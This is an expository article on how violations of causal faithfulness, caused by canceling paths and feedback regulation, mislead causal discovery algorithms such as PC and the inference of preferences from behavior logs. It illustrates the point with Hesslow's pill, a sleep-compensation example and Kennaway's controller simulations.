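# Faithfulness violations in human behavioral data and their effect on preference inference

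## The faithfulness assumption and the task of inferring preferences

Faithfulness is an assumption that researchers make when they try to learn causes from data without running an experiment. Roughly, it holds that if one thing affects another, the two will be correlated. Weinberger (2023), in *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference*, points out that this is not always true. Someone who takes up running burns more calories, but may also get hungrier and eat enough to make up the difference. The two effects on calorie balance then cancel, so the balance is the same whether or not the person runs.

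Cases like this matter for preference inference, which means estimating what people want or value from their behavior. The data usually come from a behavior log, a record of what people did, such as clicks, purchases or sensor readings, collected without an experiment. If a cause can have an effect without producing a correlation, a person can care a great deal about something and the log may not show it.

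### A small causal graph

A causal graph is a diagram of variables with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. An arrow from X to Y means that, for at least one setting of the other variables in the graph, intervening to change X while holding them fixed would change the probability of Y. The graphs in this section have no loops, so following the arrows never leads back to the starting variable.

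Zhang and Spirtes (2008), in *Detection of Unfaithfulness and Robust Causal Inference*, use a graph of five yes-or-no facts about each woman in a population: whether she takes birth control pills, whether her blood contains a certain clotting chemical, whether she is pregnant, whether she has had a thrombosis (a blood clot in a vessel), and whether she has had chest pain. The arrows run like this:

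Pill → Chemical → Thrombosis → Chest pain

Pill → Pregnancy → Thrombosis

Two variables are independent when learning the value of one doesn't change the probability of the other. They are conditionally independent given a third variable when this holds among cases with the same value of the third, that is, when Pr(A | B, C) = Pr(A | C). In this graph, pregnancy and chest pain are correlated because pregnancy makes clots more likely and clots cause pain. Among women who had a clot, however, knowing who is pregnant doesn't help predict who had pain, since pregnancy affects pain only through clots. Statisticians call restricting the comparison to these women "conditioning on" thrombosis.

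Conditioning can also create a correlation where there was none. This happens at a collider, a variable that two arrows on a path both point to, such as thrombosis on the path Chemical → Thrombosis ← Pregnancy. Once we know the value of the common effect, each cause gives us information about the other. *Causation, Prediction, and Search*, the book in which Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines set out much of this theory, illustrates this with an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Whether a car's battery is charged is unrelated to whether there is fuel in the tank. But if the car won't start and the battery is charged, an empty tank becomes more likely.

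The d-separation rule combines these observations to determine which independences a graph implies. *Causation, Prediction, and Search* pictures each path between two variables as a pipe with a valve at every variable along it. A path can follow arrows in either direction. Each valve is open until someone conditions on its variable, except at a collider, where the valve is shut until someone conditions on the collider or on one of its descendants, the variables further down the arrows. A set of variables d-separates two others if conditioning on the set leaves at least one valve shut on every path between them. The rule applies to the pill graph as follows.

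| Pair | Conditioning on | What happens to the paths | d-separated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and pregnancy | nothing | the path through the pill is open | no |
| Chemical and pregnancy | pill | the pill's valve shuts, and thrombosis is a collider | yes |
| Chemical and pregnancy | pill, thrombosis | conditioning opens the collider | no |
| Chemical and pregnancy | pill, chest pain | chest pain is a descendant of the collider, so the collider opens | no |
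| Pill and thrombosis | chemical, pregnancy | both paths shut | yes |
| Pill and thrombosis | nothing | both paths are open | no |

### The Markov condition and faithfulness

Drawing conclusions about data from a causal graph requires a principle that connects the two. Of the two principles in use, the causal Markov condition is the less disputed. It states that whenever a set of variables d-separates X and Y in the true graph, X and Y are independent given that set. This implies that variables with no causal connection are uncorrelated. Equivalently, the condition states that each variable is independent of everything it does not affect, given its direct causes.

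The Markov condition has good support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) reports a proof that it must hold if each variable depends only on its direct causes plus a random error, and the errors are independent. It also notes that randomized trials presuppose a special case of the condition. In a drug trial, for example, a coin flip decides who gets the drug, and if the treated patients recover more often, the experimenters conclude that the drug caused the difference. Without the Markov condition, that correlation would need no causal explanation. The condition fails for a graph that leaves out a common cause. If the graph above omitted the pill, the chemical and pregnancy would still be correlated, but no open path would account for the correlation.

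But the Markov condition rules out very little, because it specifies only when variables must be independent, not when they must be correlated. A complete graph, which has an arrow between every pair of variables, implies no independences, so no data can contradict it. Five variables allow 120 such graphs, one for each possible order of the variables, and all of them satisfy the Markov condition. Researchers sometimes add a mild further requirement, minimality, which rejects a graph if it would still satisfy the Markov condition after losing an arrow. This adds little because, as Zhang and Spirtes observe, every causal order has some graph that satisfies both conditions.

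Faithfulness is the assumption that every independence in the data follows from the structure of the causal graph and not from effects that happen to offset each other. Formally, if the true graph does not d-separate X and Y given Z, then X and Y are dependent given Z. If the causal Markov condition also holds, the independences in the data match the d-separations in the graph one for one, so researchers can infer the d-separations from the independences. Constraint-based discovery uses this to learn a causal graph by testing which variables are independent given which others.

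Zhang and Spirtes show that, given enough data from the pill population, the two conditions together narrow the 29,281 loop-free graphs on five variables to three. In all three, the chemical and pregnancy cause thrombosis, and thrombosis causes chest pain. The graphs differ only in the arrows touching the pill, which might cause both the chemical and pregnancy or might sit in the middle of a chain running from one to the other. Basic knowledge about the pill rules out the chains. The three graphs also give some of the same predictions about interventions. For example, inducing a clot in a woman would give her the same chance of chest pain as that seen among women who already have one.

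In *The three faces of faithfulness* (2015), Zhang and Spirtes later described two more benefits of the faithfulness assumption. It lets algorithms run faster while remaining reliable, and it lets them reach the right answer with smaller samples. They also called it the most controversial assumption in the framework, but it remains standard. In *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*, Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis (2026) list it as one of four assumptions behind constraint-based methods, along with the Markov condition, the absence of unmeasured common causes, and correct results from statistical tests.

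### Hesslow's pill

The philosopher Germund Hesslow introduced the birth control case in 1976 as a problem for theories on which a cause always raises the probability of its effect. In Hesslow's account, the pill directly raises the risk of thrombosis by producing a chemical that promotes clotting. It also lowers the risk by preventing pregnancy, which itself causes clots. If the two effects are equally large, women on the pill get clots as often as women off it.

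Suppose the effects are linear. Let *a* be the effect of the pill on the chemical, *b* the effect of the chemical on thrombosis, *c* the negative effect of the pill on pregnancy, and *d* the effect of pregnancy on thrombosis. The total effect of the pill on thrombosis is *ab* + *cd*, which is zero when *cd* = −*ab*. Two or more causal routes between the same variables are called canceling paths when their effects sum to zero. According to the last row of the table, the pill and thrombosis are connected in the graph without conditioning on any variable, but they are independent in the data. This is a faithfulness violation, an independence in the data that the true causal graph does not imply.

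Both of Hesslow's effects are real, but he only supposed that they balance exactly. *Combined hormonal contraception and the risk of venous thromboembolism*, a 2016 guideline from the American Society for Reproductive Medicine, puts the rate of venous clots per 10,000 woman-years at 1 to 5 for women who are neither pregnant nor on hormones, 3 to 15 for users of combined hormonal contraceptives, 5 to 20 in pregnancy, and 40 to 65 in the period after birth. A newer Danish study of about 1.4 million women and girls, summarized in HealthDay's *Venous Thromboembolism Risk Higher for Certain Hormonal Contraceptives*, found 2.0 clots per 10,000 person-years without hormonal contraception and 10.0 on combined pills.

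Pregnancies would cancel that difference if they raised the non-users' average to 10. If the rate is 2 for non-users who are not pregnant and 20, the top of the guideline's range, for those who are, about 44 percent of non-users would have to be pregnant at any given moment. Counting the dangerous weeks after birth lowers that figure somewhat, but no modern population comes near it. Nothing in the biology adjusts one path to match the other, so an exact balance would be a coincidence. The runner's case is different because appetite responds to exercise.

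When paths cancel, the zero correlation is still accurate. Weinberger notes in *Path-Specific Effects* that someone who already has the right graph would correctly conclude that the pill makes no net difference to thrombosis in that population. The mistake is to infer the graph from the zero correlation and conclude that the pill and clotting are causally unrelated. That conclusion will be wrong about other populations, such as women who would not have become pregnant anyway, for whom only the harmful path remains. Pregnancy records would reveal the error, because pill users have more clots among non-pregnant women, but a data set without those records can't be checked this way.

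Correlations can also cancel across people. *Causation, Prediction, and Search* reproduces a textbook example by the statistician Maurice Kendall, with 450 patients, some of whom receive a treatment. Overall, two thirds of both the treated and the untreated recover. But 67 percent of the treated recover in each sex, compared with 56 percent of untreated men and 83 percent of untreated women. The treatment is associated with better results for men and worse results for women, and the two associations cancel exactly in the combined table. Opposing tastes could easily cancel in a similar way. If violence in a film attracts half of an audience and repels the other half, pooled viewing figures may make viewers appear indifferent to it.

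### From behavior logs to preferences

A behavior log records what a person clicked, bought or set the thermostat to, but not what the person wanted. Inferring that requires a model of how preferences lead to actions, and there are three main ways to get one.

- **Choice models and reward models** assign each option a score for how much people value it, on the supposition that they tend to pick or rate higher what they like better; a reward model is typically a neural network that learns such scores from people's comparisons and can then score options nobody has judged.
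- **Inverse reinforcement learning** takes a whole sequence of actions and searches for a goal, written as a numerical reward, that would make those actions a sensible plan.
- **Learning a causal graph of what moves behavior** treats the log as a discovery problem, so that if price turns out to affect purchases and color does not, the analyst infers that buyers care about price and not about color.

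Only causal graph learning formally assumes faithfulness. When a discovery program finds that color and purchases are independent and deletes the arrow between them, faithfulness justifies the deletion. Choice models, reward models and inverse reinforcement learning need not test for independence. They rely on a related assumption, that a person with different preferences would have acted differently at least some of the time.

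Bayes' rule shows how much hangs on this. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a citizen privately supports the government or opposes it, and the log records that the citizen praised it in public. The odds of support after seeing the praise are the odds beforehand multiplied by

Pr(praise | supports) / Pr(praise | opposes).

If opponents are too frightened to stay silent, everyone praises, so the ratio is 1 and the odds do not change. The preference is then not identifiable from the log, meaning that no amount of this kind of data can determine it.

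One of the two assumptions can fail while the other holds. Steel (2006) points out that if every member of a population has the same value of X, then X and Y are independent even when X causes Y. For example, if every household in a town wants its rooms equally warm, comparing households will show no correlation between how much warmth people want and how much heating they buy, even though wanting warmth causes them to buy heating. If the price of heating varies, researchers can still use a choice model to infer something about this preference from how much money people give up to stay warm. The frightened citizen is a harder case for every method, because the public record is the same under either preference.

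People violate these assumptions in several ordinary ways. One is regulation, in which a person, body or device acts to keep some quantity near a chosen value, so the influences it opposes leave little trace in that quantity. Another is concealment, in which people hide what they want or claim to want something else. A third is strategic behavior, in which people choose their actions with an observer or opponent in mind. For example, a poker player may bluff at random so that the size of a bet reveals less about the cards.

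## How a canceled correlation misleads a discovery algorithm

The PC algorithm is the best-known method of constraint-based discovery. It returns a graph in which some lines have arrowheads and others don't. When effects along different paths cancel, the graph can be wrong even if the result of every independence test is correct.

### The PC algorithm

PC runs in four steps.

1. **Start with all edges.** Draw a line between every pair of variables.
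2. **Delete edges.** For each pair, look for a set of other variables given which the two are independent. PC tries the empty set first, then single variables, then larger sets, and it conditions only on variables that still have a line to one of the pair. When it finds a set that works, it deletes the line and records the set.
3. **Orient colliders.** Find every triple A – B – C in which A and C have no line between them. If the set recorded for A and C does not contain B, draw both arrows into B.
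4. **Propagate directions.** If A → B – C, A and C have no line between them, and B is not a collider, then the second line must point away from B. Other directions follow from the ban on loops.

On the pill graph, with correct tests, PC deletes the line between the chemical and pregnancy after conditioning on the pill. Thrombosis isn't in the set that separates them, so PC directs the lines from the chemical and pregnancy into thrombosis. The line between thrombosis and chest pain can't also point into thrombosis, because thrombosis is in the set that separates chest pain from the chemical, so PC directs that line toward chest pain. The two lines at the pill stay undirected.

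*A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption* (Spirtes and Zhang, 2014) explains which assumption each step needs. If the tests are correct, the Markov condition alone guarantees that the lines that remain after step 2 are right. The deletions need adjacency-faithfulness, the part of faithfulness under which a direct cause and its effect are dependent whatever else one conditions on. Step 3 needs another part, orientation-faithfulness, which concerns triples like A – B – C. If B is a collider, A and C are dependent given any set that contains B, and if B is not a collider, they are dependent given any set that lacks B. This assumption lets PC save time by checking only the one set it recorded, while the slower algorithm it is based on checks all of them.

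### A person who protects their sleep

Suppose some of a person's days start early, which cuts into their sleep. The person knows about the early starts in advance and compensates by going to bed earlier. Let X be the sleep that the next day's demands take away, C how much earlier the person goes to bed, and S how long they sleep, all in hours relative to the person's average:

C = X + e₁

S = −X + C + e₂

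The terms e₁ and e₂ are independent random slips, such as a misjudged bedtime or a noisy street. Let X have variance 1 and each slip variance 0.04, so demands typically vary by an hour and the slips by about 12 minutes. The true graph has three arrows: X → C, X → S and C → S.

Substituting the first equation into the second gives S = e₁ + e₂. Demands have dropped out entirely, and sleep varies only with the slips. C has variance 1.04 and S has variance 0.08, so the correlations are:

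corr(X, S) = 0

corr(X, C) = 1 / √1.04 ≈ 0.98

corr(C, S) = 0.04 / √(1.04 × 0.08) ≈ 0.14

The partial correlation of X and S given C, which is their correlation once the linear influence of C is taken out of both, is

(0 − 0.981 × 0.139) / √((1 − 0.981²)(1 − 0.139²)) ≈ −0.70.

So among nights with the same bedtime, those before demanding days are clearly shorter. With enough data for every test to give the correct result, PC takes these steps.

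| Pair | Conditioning on | Correlation | What PC does |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and S | nothing | 0 | deletes the line, records the empty set |
| X and C | nothing | 0.98 | keeps the line |
| C and S | nothing | 0.14 | keeps the line |
| X and C | S | 0.99 | keeps the line |
| C and S | X | 0.71 | keeps the line |
| X and S | C | −0.70 | never runs this test |

The surviving lines form the triple X – C – S. The set recorded for X and S is empty, so it does not contain C, and PC draws both arrows into C:

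X → C ← S

PC has lost the arrow from demands to sleep and reversed the arrow from bedtime to sleep. According to this graph, neither demands nor bedtime affects how long the person sleeps. It predicts that if something stopped the person from going to bed early, they would sleep as long as before. In fact, they would lose an hour of sleep for every hour of demands. The graph also doesn't show that the person is protecting their sleep.

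Running the skipped test would not help, because a collider at C predicts that X and S become dependent given C, which they do. The wrong graph also reproduces every variance and correlation if X and S are independent and C = X + 0.5S + e₃, where the slip e₃ has variance 0.02. When the slips follow a normal distribution, the two models generate the same distribution of data, so we could not distinguish them however many nights we recorded.

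This is also the favorable case, since it assumes that PC detects the correlation of 0.14 between bedtime and sleep. A test at the usual 5 percent level needs about 400 nights of records, or 13 months, for an 80 percent chance of detecting it. With 100 nights, the chance is about 28 percent. When the test fails to detect the correlation, PC deletes that line too, and sleep ends up connected to nothing. About 15 nights would be enough to detect either of the strong partial correlations, −0.70 and 0.71, but PC never tests a pair again after deleting its line.

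The algebra comes from *Regression, Thermostats, Causal Inference* (2021), a class exercise by the statistician Cosma Shalizi. The outdoor temperature in the exercise corresponds to demands, the heating and cooling system to bedtime, and the indoor temperature to sleep. Shalizi points out that an ordinary regression on all the variables still gets the effects right, as long as control is imperfect. Here, regressing S on X and C gives the true effects, −1 and +1.

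The regression needs three things that PC did not have or use. First, the log must include the compensation, because X and S alone are uncorrelated. Second, the analyst must know that sleep is the outcome. Regressing C on X and S instead gives coefficients of 1 and 0.5, which describe the wrong graph. Third, the compensation must be noisy enough. The more precisely the person compensates, the harder it is to detect the compensation from the log. With 100 nights, the standard error on the effect of demands is about 0.1. If the person's bedtime slips shrank from 12 minutes to about one, the standard error would rise to about 1, as large as the effect itself. With no slips, X and C would be equal every night, and the regression could not separate their effects.

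### When paths cancel

Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013), in *Geometry of the Faithfulness Assumption in Causal Inference*, give the general condition for linear models. Number three variables in causal order and write *a*₁₂ for the direct effect of the first on the second, and so on. If X₁ has variance 1, then

cov(X₁, X₃) = *a*₁₃ + *a*₁₂*a*₂₃.

In the sleep example, the direct effect is −1 and the effect through bedtime is 1 × 1, so they add up to zero. In a larger graph, the covariance between two variables has one term for every route that goes backward along arrows from one variable to some source, then forward along arrows to the other. Either part of the route can have no steps. If the error terms are scaled to variance 1, each term is the product of the coefficients along its route, and the correlation is zero when the terms add up to zero.

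Confounding by a common cause can also cancel a real effect. *Uniform consistency in causal inference* (Robins, Scheines and colleagues, 2003) gives an example with smoking and disease. In standardized units, smoking raises disease by 0.72, while an unmeasured factor raises smoking by 0.9 and lowers disease by 0.8. The factor therefore contributes 0.9 × −0.8 = −0.72 to the correlation, which leaves smoking and disease uncorrelated even though smoking has a large effect. Regression can't recover the effect because it can't adjust for the unmeasured factor.

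Uhler and colleagues also observe that the problem disappears in the three-variable case if the analyst already knows the causal order. The analyst then only has to test whether each coefficient is zero, given the earlier variables. PC is vulnerable because it works without an order and so has to infer structure from every independence it finds.

### Detectable and undetectable violations

Zhang and Spirtes call a faithfulness violation detectable if no causal graph fits the pattern of independences it produces, and undetectable if the pattern fits a wrong graph, as in the sleep example.

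One of their detectable cases comes from a story by the philosopher Michael McDermott. A right-handed terrorist is about to press a detonator when a dog bites his right hand, so he presses it with his left. The bite affects which hand he uses, and whether he presses the button affects whether the bomb explodes, but the bite makes no difference to the explosion. The true graph is the chain Bite → Button → Explosion. In the data, bite and explosion are independent, both with and without conditioning on the button. No graph on these three variables implies these two independences and no others. If the button is a collider, bite and explosion should be dependent when we condition on it, and if it isn't, they should be dependent when we don't. An analyst who tests for both independences will know that something is wrong.

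The cancellation in Hesslow's pill example is also detectable if the data include the clotting chemical. Suppose the two paths cancel exactly. PC finds that the pill and thrombosis are independent, records the empty set as their separating set, and wrongly makes pregnancy a collider because it isn't in that set. But the pill and thrombosis are also independent given the chemical and pregnancy together, which by the same rule means that pregnancy is not a collider. A more cautious algorithm can detect this conflict and leave the edges undirected.

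If the chemical is missing from the data, the pill has a direct arrow to thrombosis and the three remaining variables form a triangle, with an arrow between each pair. When the pill's effects on thrombosis cancel out, the data perfectly fit Pill → Pregnancy ← Thrombosis. Zhang and Spirtes prove that if the Markov condition and minimality hold, every undetectable violation of faithfulness involves a triangle in the true graph in which some cancellation makes two of the variables independent.

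An extra measurement can therefore make an undetectable violation detectable. Zhang and Spirtes add blood flow as a step between pregnancy and thrombosis, which breaks the triangle, and then no graph fits the canceled data. Recording time in bed would do the same for the sleeper, if bedtime affects sleep only through time in bed. PC would then return an undirected chain from demands to bedtime to time in bed to sleep. This chain implies that demands and sleep are correlated, but they are uncorrelated in the data. The analyst would then know not to trust this graph, but still wouldn't know the right one.

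A preference for simple explanations makes an undetectable violation worse. Zhang and Spirtes note that a graph that is faithful to the data is always simpler than any other graph that fits equally well, and that standard model-selection methods would pick it. For the sleeper, the wrong graph has two arrows and the true one has three. Methods that score whole graphs by fit and simplicity will therefore make the same mistake as PC, even though they never delete an edge based on a single test.

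### Is exact cancellation too rare to matter?

The usual defense of faithfulness is that exact cancellation has probability zero. In *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* (2003), Zhang and Spirtes call this perhaps the most powerful and most common defense. The three coefficients of a triangle can be represented as a point in a cube. The points where *a*₁₃ = −*a*₁₂*a*₂₃ form a curved surface, which has no volume (Lebesgue measure zero), so a point drawn from any smooth probability distribution has probability zero of landing on it. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines proved this for linear models in general, and Christopher Meek extended it to discrete variables in 1995.

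*Homogeneity, selection, and the faithfulness condition* (Steel, 2006) illustrates the intuition with a bathtub. If one child climbs out while another climbs in, the water level will almost certainly change, because it stays constant only if the two displace exactly the same amount of water at every moment. Someone who saw the level stay constant would infer that nobody had got in or out.

But the theorem doesn't describe how the coefficients get their values. Steel notes that a rule giving zero probability to every set of measure zero would make us certain in advance that no two quantities are ever equal. Weinberger (2017), in *Faithfulness, Coordination and Causal Coincidences*, raises a more basic puzzle. The population a model describes fixes the model's coefficients, so it is unclear what it means to give them a probability. Steel answers by treating the probability as a description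 of a physical process that sets the coefficients, and then asking what that process is like.

Andersen, in *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters*, argues that the processes that shape living things often favor causal effects that balance out. She compares faithfulness violations to rational numbers, which also have measure zero among the real numbers but come up constantly, because people don't find numbers by drawing them at random from a line. Her main example is sea slugs that live in estuaries, where salinity changes with the tides. Slugs whose internal salinity was disturbed by these changes died, while those whose ion pumps offset the changes left offspring. In the survivors, internal and external salinity are independent across the range of conditions they normally live in, although external salinity affects the cells in several ways. A biologist who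 didn't know about the pumps and relied on the correlations would conclude that salt water doesn't affect the slugs.

People also create balances on purpose. Steel quotes the philosophers Nancy Cartwright and Kevin Hoover, who both argue that planners and policymakers try to produce the cancellations that the theorem rules out. To examine the argument, he imagines a city that widens and resurfaces its roads. Better roads prevent accidents but encourage speeding, and at first deaths go up. The city then hires more traffic police and raises fines, but its budget is tight, so it does just enough to bring the net effect on deaths back to zero. If it succeeds, road improvement affects deaths by two routes but is uncorrelated with them.

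Steel doubts that such cases are common. He thinks they require both selection, a process that pushes the coefficients toward balance, and homogeneity, meaning that nothing else disturbs the coefficients afterward. Cartwright and Hoover show at most that selection is common. In a real city, drivers' habits, cars and policing keep changing, so the balance would drift. Steel thinks homogeneity is rare in the complex systems where people use causal discovery. He does find it in gene knockout experiments, where the animals come from nearly identical laboratory strains and a second gene sometimes makes up for a disabled one.

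Steel's argument works well against a balance that someone sets once and leaves alone, but less well against the sleeper, who adjusts every night. If early starts become more frequent or falling asleep takes longer, the sleeper can change their bedtime to match. Andersen makes a similar point about the slugs, whose pumps keep working as the water changes. Such disturbances don't undo the cancellation if the compensation responds to them, which is why feedback matters so much for behavioral data.

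### Near-violations and sample size

No one compensates perfectly. Shalizi notes that if the thermostat's response is 0.999 instead of 1, the effects no longer cancel exactly and everything works as usual. That holds with unlimited data, but in a real log the remaining correlation may be too weak to detect. Suppose the sleeper makes up only a share *k* of the sleep that demands take away, so that C = *k*X + e₁. The table gives the correlation between demands and sleep, and the number of nights needed for an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

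| Share made up | Correlation of demands and sleep | Nights needed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | −0.33 | about 70 |
| 95% | −0.17 | about 260 |
| 99% | −0.035 | about 6,300 (17 years) |
| 99.9% | −0.0035 | about 630,000 (1,700 years) |
| 100% | 0 | no number is enough |

A near-violation is a dependence too weak to be distinguished from independence in a sample of realistic size. It misleads PC in the same way as an exact violation but does not require a coincidence of probability zero. Andersen adds that the way people collect data can produce one. If a system returns to balance within 50 milliseconds and an instrument samples it every 500 milliseconds, the instrument misses every disturbance. The same happens if the system oscillates and the samples always fall at the same point in the cycle.

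Uhler and colleagues measured how common near-violations are. They used a stricter assumption called λ-strong-faithfulness, which requires every correlation or partial correlation that the graph does not force to be zero to be larger than a threshold λ. They generated 10,000 random graphs per setting, drew each coefficient uniformly between −1 and 1, and counted how often the assumption failed. Even in sparse networks of ten variables averaging two neighbors each, it failed nearly always at a threshold of 0.1, about 90 percent of the time at 0.01, and about 70 percent at 0.001. Detecting a correlation of 0.1 with 80 percent power takes about 780 observations, and detecting one of 0.001 takes nearly eight million. So even with millions of observations, most of these small networks would contain at least one dependence too weak to detect.

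Some of these failures are harmless because the effect involved is tiny. Others come from cancellation, and the shape of the graph determines how many. In a tree, only one path connects any two variables, so nothing can cancel. Uhler and colleagues prove that for a ten-variable tree at a threshold of 0.01, at least 9 percent of the possible coefficients give a near-violation. For a ten-variable network in which eight variables each connect to the other two, the minimum is above 99.9 percent. Making all the effects large greatly reduces the problem in trees but hardly at all in the second network, where large effects can cancel as easily as small ones. Behavior probably resembles the second network more, since people usually have several ways to respond to the same pressure.

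These percentages assume the coefficients are drawn from a uniform distribution, which is not considered realistic. Uhler and colleagues note that the percentages would be worse if the distribution had more weight near zero and better if it had more weight at the extremes. The percentages would also be worse for a system that adjusts itself toward balance, for the reasons Andersen gives.

Collecting more data can't fully solve the problem. A method is pointwise consistent if, for any particular true model, its chance of error shrinks to zero as the sample grows. Methods like PC have this property under the Markov and faithfulness assumptions. A method is uniformly consistent if a single sample size can keep the chance of error low for every model the assumptions allow. Robins and colleagues proved that no method for inferring causal effects from observational data can achieve this in the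 standard cases they study, where unmeasured common causes may exist. Spirtes and Zhang report that the impossibility extends to learning causal structure even without unmeasured common causes.

As the table shows, 6,300 nights of records are enough to detect the remaining correlation if a person makes up 99 percent of lost sleep, but not if they make up 99.9 percent. For any number of nights, some degree of compensation short of 100 percent leaves a correlation too small to detect, and faithfulness excludes only 100 percent. An analyst who doesn't know how fully the person compensates therefore can't say how much data would be enough.

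Assuming strong faithfulness would restore the guarantee by ruling out near-violations. But Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026), in *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards*, point out that the measure-zero argument can't justify this assumption, because the near-violations it excludes have nonzero volume. They also cite 2025 simulations by Olko and colleagues in which strong faithfulness held less often as graphs became denser, including in nonlinear models.

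Kugler and colleagues complain more broadly that the field prefers ordinary faithfulness by convention. They compare it with covariance-faithfulness, the assumption that correlations and partial correlations are zero only where the graph requires it. Covariance-faithfulness would also be enough to recover a graph, up to the usual ambiguity about the direction of some arrows. Neither assumption implies the other, because variables can be uncorrelated and still dependent. The original measure-zero argument concerned linear models with normally distributed errors, where the two assumptions coincide, so it supports both equally. They call the two assumptions "equally untestable" and find no principled reason why one became standard and the other got little attention.

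"Untestable" is slightly too strong, since Zhang and Spirtes show that data can reveal some violations, but it is accurate for triangles like the sleeper's, where the wrong graph fits perfectly. Covariance-faithfulness would not help there either, because demands and sleep have zero correlation even though the true graph does not require it. An analyst needs information from outside the correlations to choose the right graph, such as knowing that bedtime comes before sleep.

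## How regulation removes correlations

The sleeper in the last section knew in advance which days would start early, but most regulation doesn't require foresight. A thermostat turns up the furnace when a room gets cold, whatever the cause.

In a house with a good thermostat, the furnace burns more fuel on cold days and the indoor temperature hardly changes. Someone who compared the records without knowing how heating works would find the indoor temperature uncorrelated with both fuel use and the outdoor temperature. They might conclude that cold weather increases fuel use but that neither affects the indoor temperature.

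Economists call this Friedman's thermostat. In *The Fed's Thermostat*, Milton Friedman (2003) compared the US Federal Reserve, which sets the growth of the money supply, to a thermostat. The quantity equation, MV = Py, relates the quantity of money M and the velocity V at which it circulates to the price level P and output y. To keep prices stable, the Fed has to change M to offset movements in V and y. By 1997 velocity had climbed to nearly 20 percent above its trend, and by 2003 it had fallen back. The Fed held money growth to 3.2 percent a year during the rise and raised it to 7.5 percent during the fall. Inflation stayed low throughout, so money growth more than doubled with little visible effect on prices, even though Friedman believed that money growth drives inflation.

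Friedman had first tried out the idea in a May 2000 conversation, which Taylor (2001) published as *An Interview with Milton Friedman*. In it, he dated a "breakdown in the relation between money and GDP" to the early 1990s and said he was baffled by how the Fed had learned to regulate so well. The breakdown alone can't show that better regulation was the cause, because the correlation would also have disappeared if money had stopped affecting the economy.

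### The parts of a controller

*When causation does not imply correlation* (Kennaway, 2013) uses four quantities to describe a feedback controller. The table shows them for a heated room and for a driver keeping a steady speed on a hilly road. The driver example comes from an economics blog that Washington Monthly quoted.

| Quantity | Heated room | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived quantity, P | temperature at the thermostat | speed |
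| Reference value, R | setting on the dial | speed the driver wants |
| Output, O | heat from the furnace | pressure on the gas pedal |
| Disturbance, D | weather, open windows, visitors | hills, wind |

P is the controlled variable as the controller senses it, which may differ from what an outsider measures. A thermostat responds only to its own temperature, not the whole room's. R is the value at which the controller holds P. In a living thing, R is somewhere inside the body and can be hard to find. O is the compensating action, and D is every other influence on P. The controller acts on the error, R − P. Since P affects O and O affects P, the causal graph contains a loop, unlike the graphs in the earlier sections.

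A controller also draws on a source of energy, unlike things that merely resist change. Kennaway contrasts it with a ball in a bowl. A steady push moves the ball up the side until gravity balances the push, so the ball's position is proportional to the force and the two remain correlated. A good controller can bring P all the way back to R while the push continues.

### Kennaway's simulation

Kennaway's simplest controller obeys two equations:

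dO/dt = k(R − P)

P = O + D

The output keeps changing for as long as there is an error, and it changes faster when the error is larger. The gain, k, sets how quickly the controller responds. With k = 100, it settles about a hundredth of a second after a sudden change. Kennaway held R at 0 and let D drift randomly, so that values of D a second or more apart were unrelated. A run of 1,000 seconds, in steps of a thousandth of a second, gave these correlations:

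| Pair | Direct causal link? | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| O and P | yes, in both directions | 0.002 |
| P and D | yes, D affects P | 0.043 |
| O and D | no, D affects O only through P | −0.999 |

The two directly linked pairs look unrelated, while the pair without a direct link looks almost identical apart from the sign.

The correlation between O and P is near zero because the controller responds to P by changing the *rate* at which O moves. With R = 0, the first equation says that P = −(1/k) dO/dt. A quantity that stays within bounds is uncorrelated with its own rate of change in the long run. It passes through any given level about as often on the way up as on the way down, so knowing the level doesn't help predict the direction. Formally, the average of O × dO/dt over a run of length T is

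(O(T)² − O(0)²) / 2T,

which shrinks to zero as T grows.

The other two correlations follow from this one. Since D = P − O, and P and O are uncorrelated, their variances add up: var(D) = var(P) + var(O). The disturbance splits into a part that gets through to P and a part that O absorbs. Writing σ for a standard deviation,

corr(P, D) = σ(P) / σ(D)

corr(O, D) = −σ(O) / σ(D).

Kennaway measures the controller's performance by dividing the standard deviation of the disturbance by that of the error, which gave 23.2 in this run. The correlation between P and D should therefore be 1/23.2, or 0.043, and the measured value matched. As the controller improves, this correlation approaches zero and the correlation between O and D approaches −1.

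| σ(D) / σ(P) | Correlation of P and D | Correlation of O and D |
|---|---|---|
| 1.02 | 0.98 | −0.20 |
| 2 | 0.50 | −0.87 |
| 10 | 0.10 | −0.995 |
| 23.2 | 0.043 | −0.999 |
| 100 | 0.01 | −0.99995 |

Kennaway counts both small correlations as indistinguishable from zero, because unrelated signals that drift this slowly can easily have a correlation of up to about 0.05 by chance in a run of this length. Algebraically, the true correlation between output and controlled variable is zero, but the disturbance and controlled variable have a small real correlation that a long enough run would reveal. This second case is therefore a near-violation of faithfulness.

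The zero correlation between a quantity and its rate of change does not depend on canceling paths. Kennaway shows the same effect in a capacitor, an electrical component whose current is proportional to the rate of change of the voltage. When an experimenter varies the voltage, it affects the current by a single direct path, yet the correlation is zero. Frequent measurements still reveal the link, because voltage and current form smooth curves when plotted against each other. When Kennaway sampled a randomly varying voltage at intervals too long for one value to help predict the next, the plot became a shapeless cloud, and no statistical measure of dependence could detect the connection.

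### Hidden and fast disturbances

In practice, nobody can measure every influence on a controlled variable. Kennaway split the disturbance D into a measured part with 90 percent of the variance and an unmeasured part with the remaining 10 percent. When all of D is measured, O + D equals P exactly, so an analyst could find the relation by adding the two. When only the measured part of D was added to O, the correlation between the sum and P fell from 1 to 0.13. The unmeasured part had a standard deviation of 0.318, compared with only 0.046 for P, so it obscured the small changes in P that the analyst was trying to explain. Better control would make those changes even smaller.

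The pattern changes when disturbances come faster than the controller can respond. Kennaway reran the simulations with a controller that took about a second to settle and disturbances that changed within a tenth of a second. This controller barely reduces the variation in the controlled variable, P, as in the first row of the table above. The disturbance therefore shows up almost undiminished in P, and the output is only weakly related to the disturbance. The output and P remain uncorrelated, since one is still the rate of change of the other.

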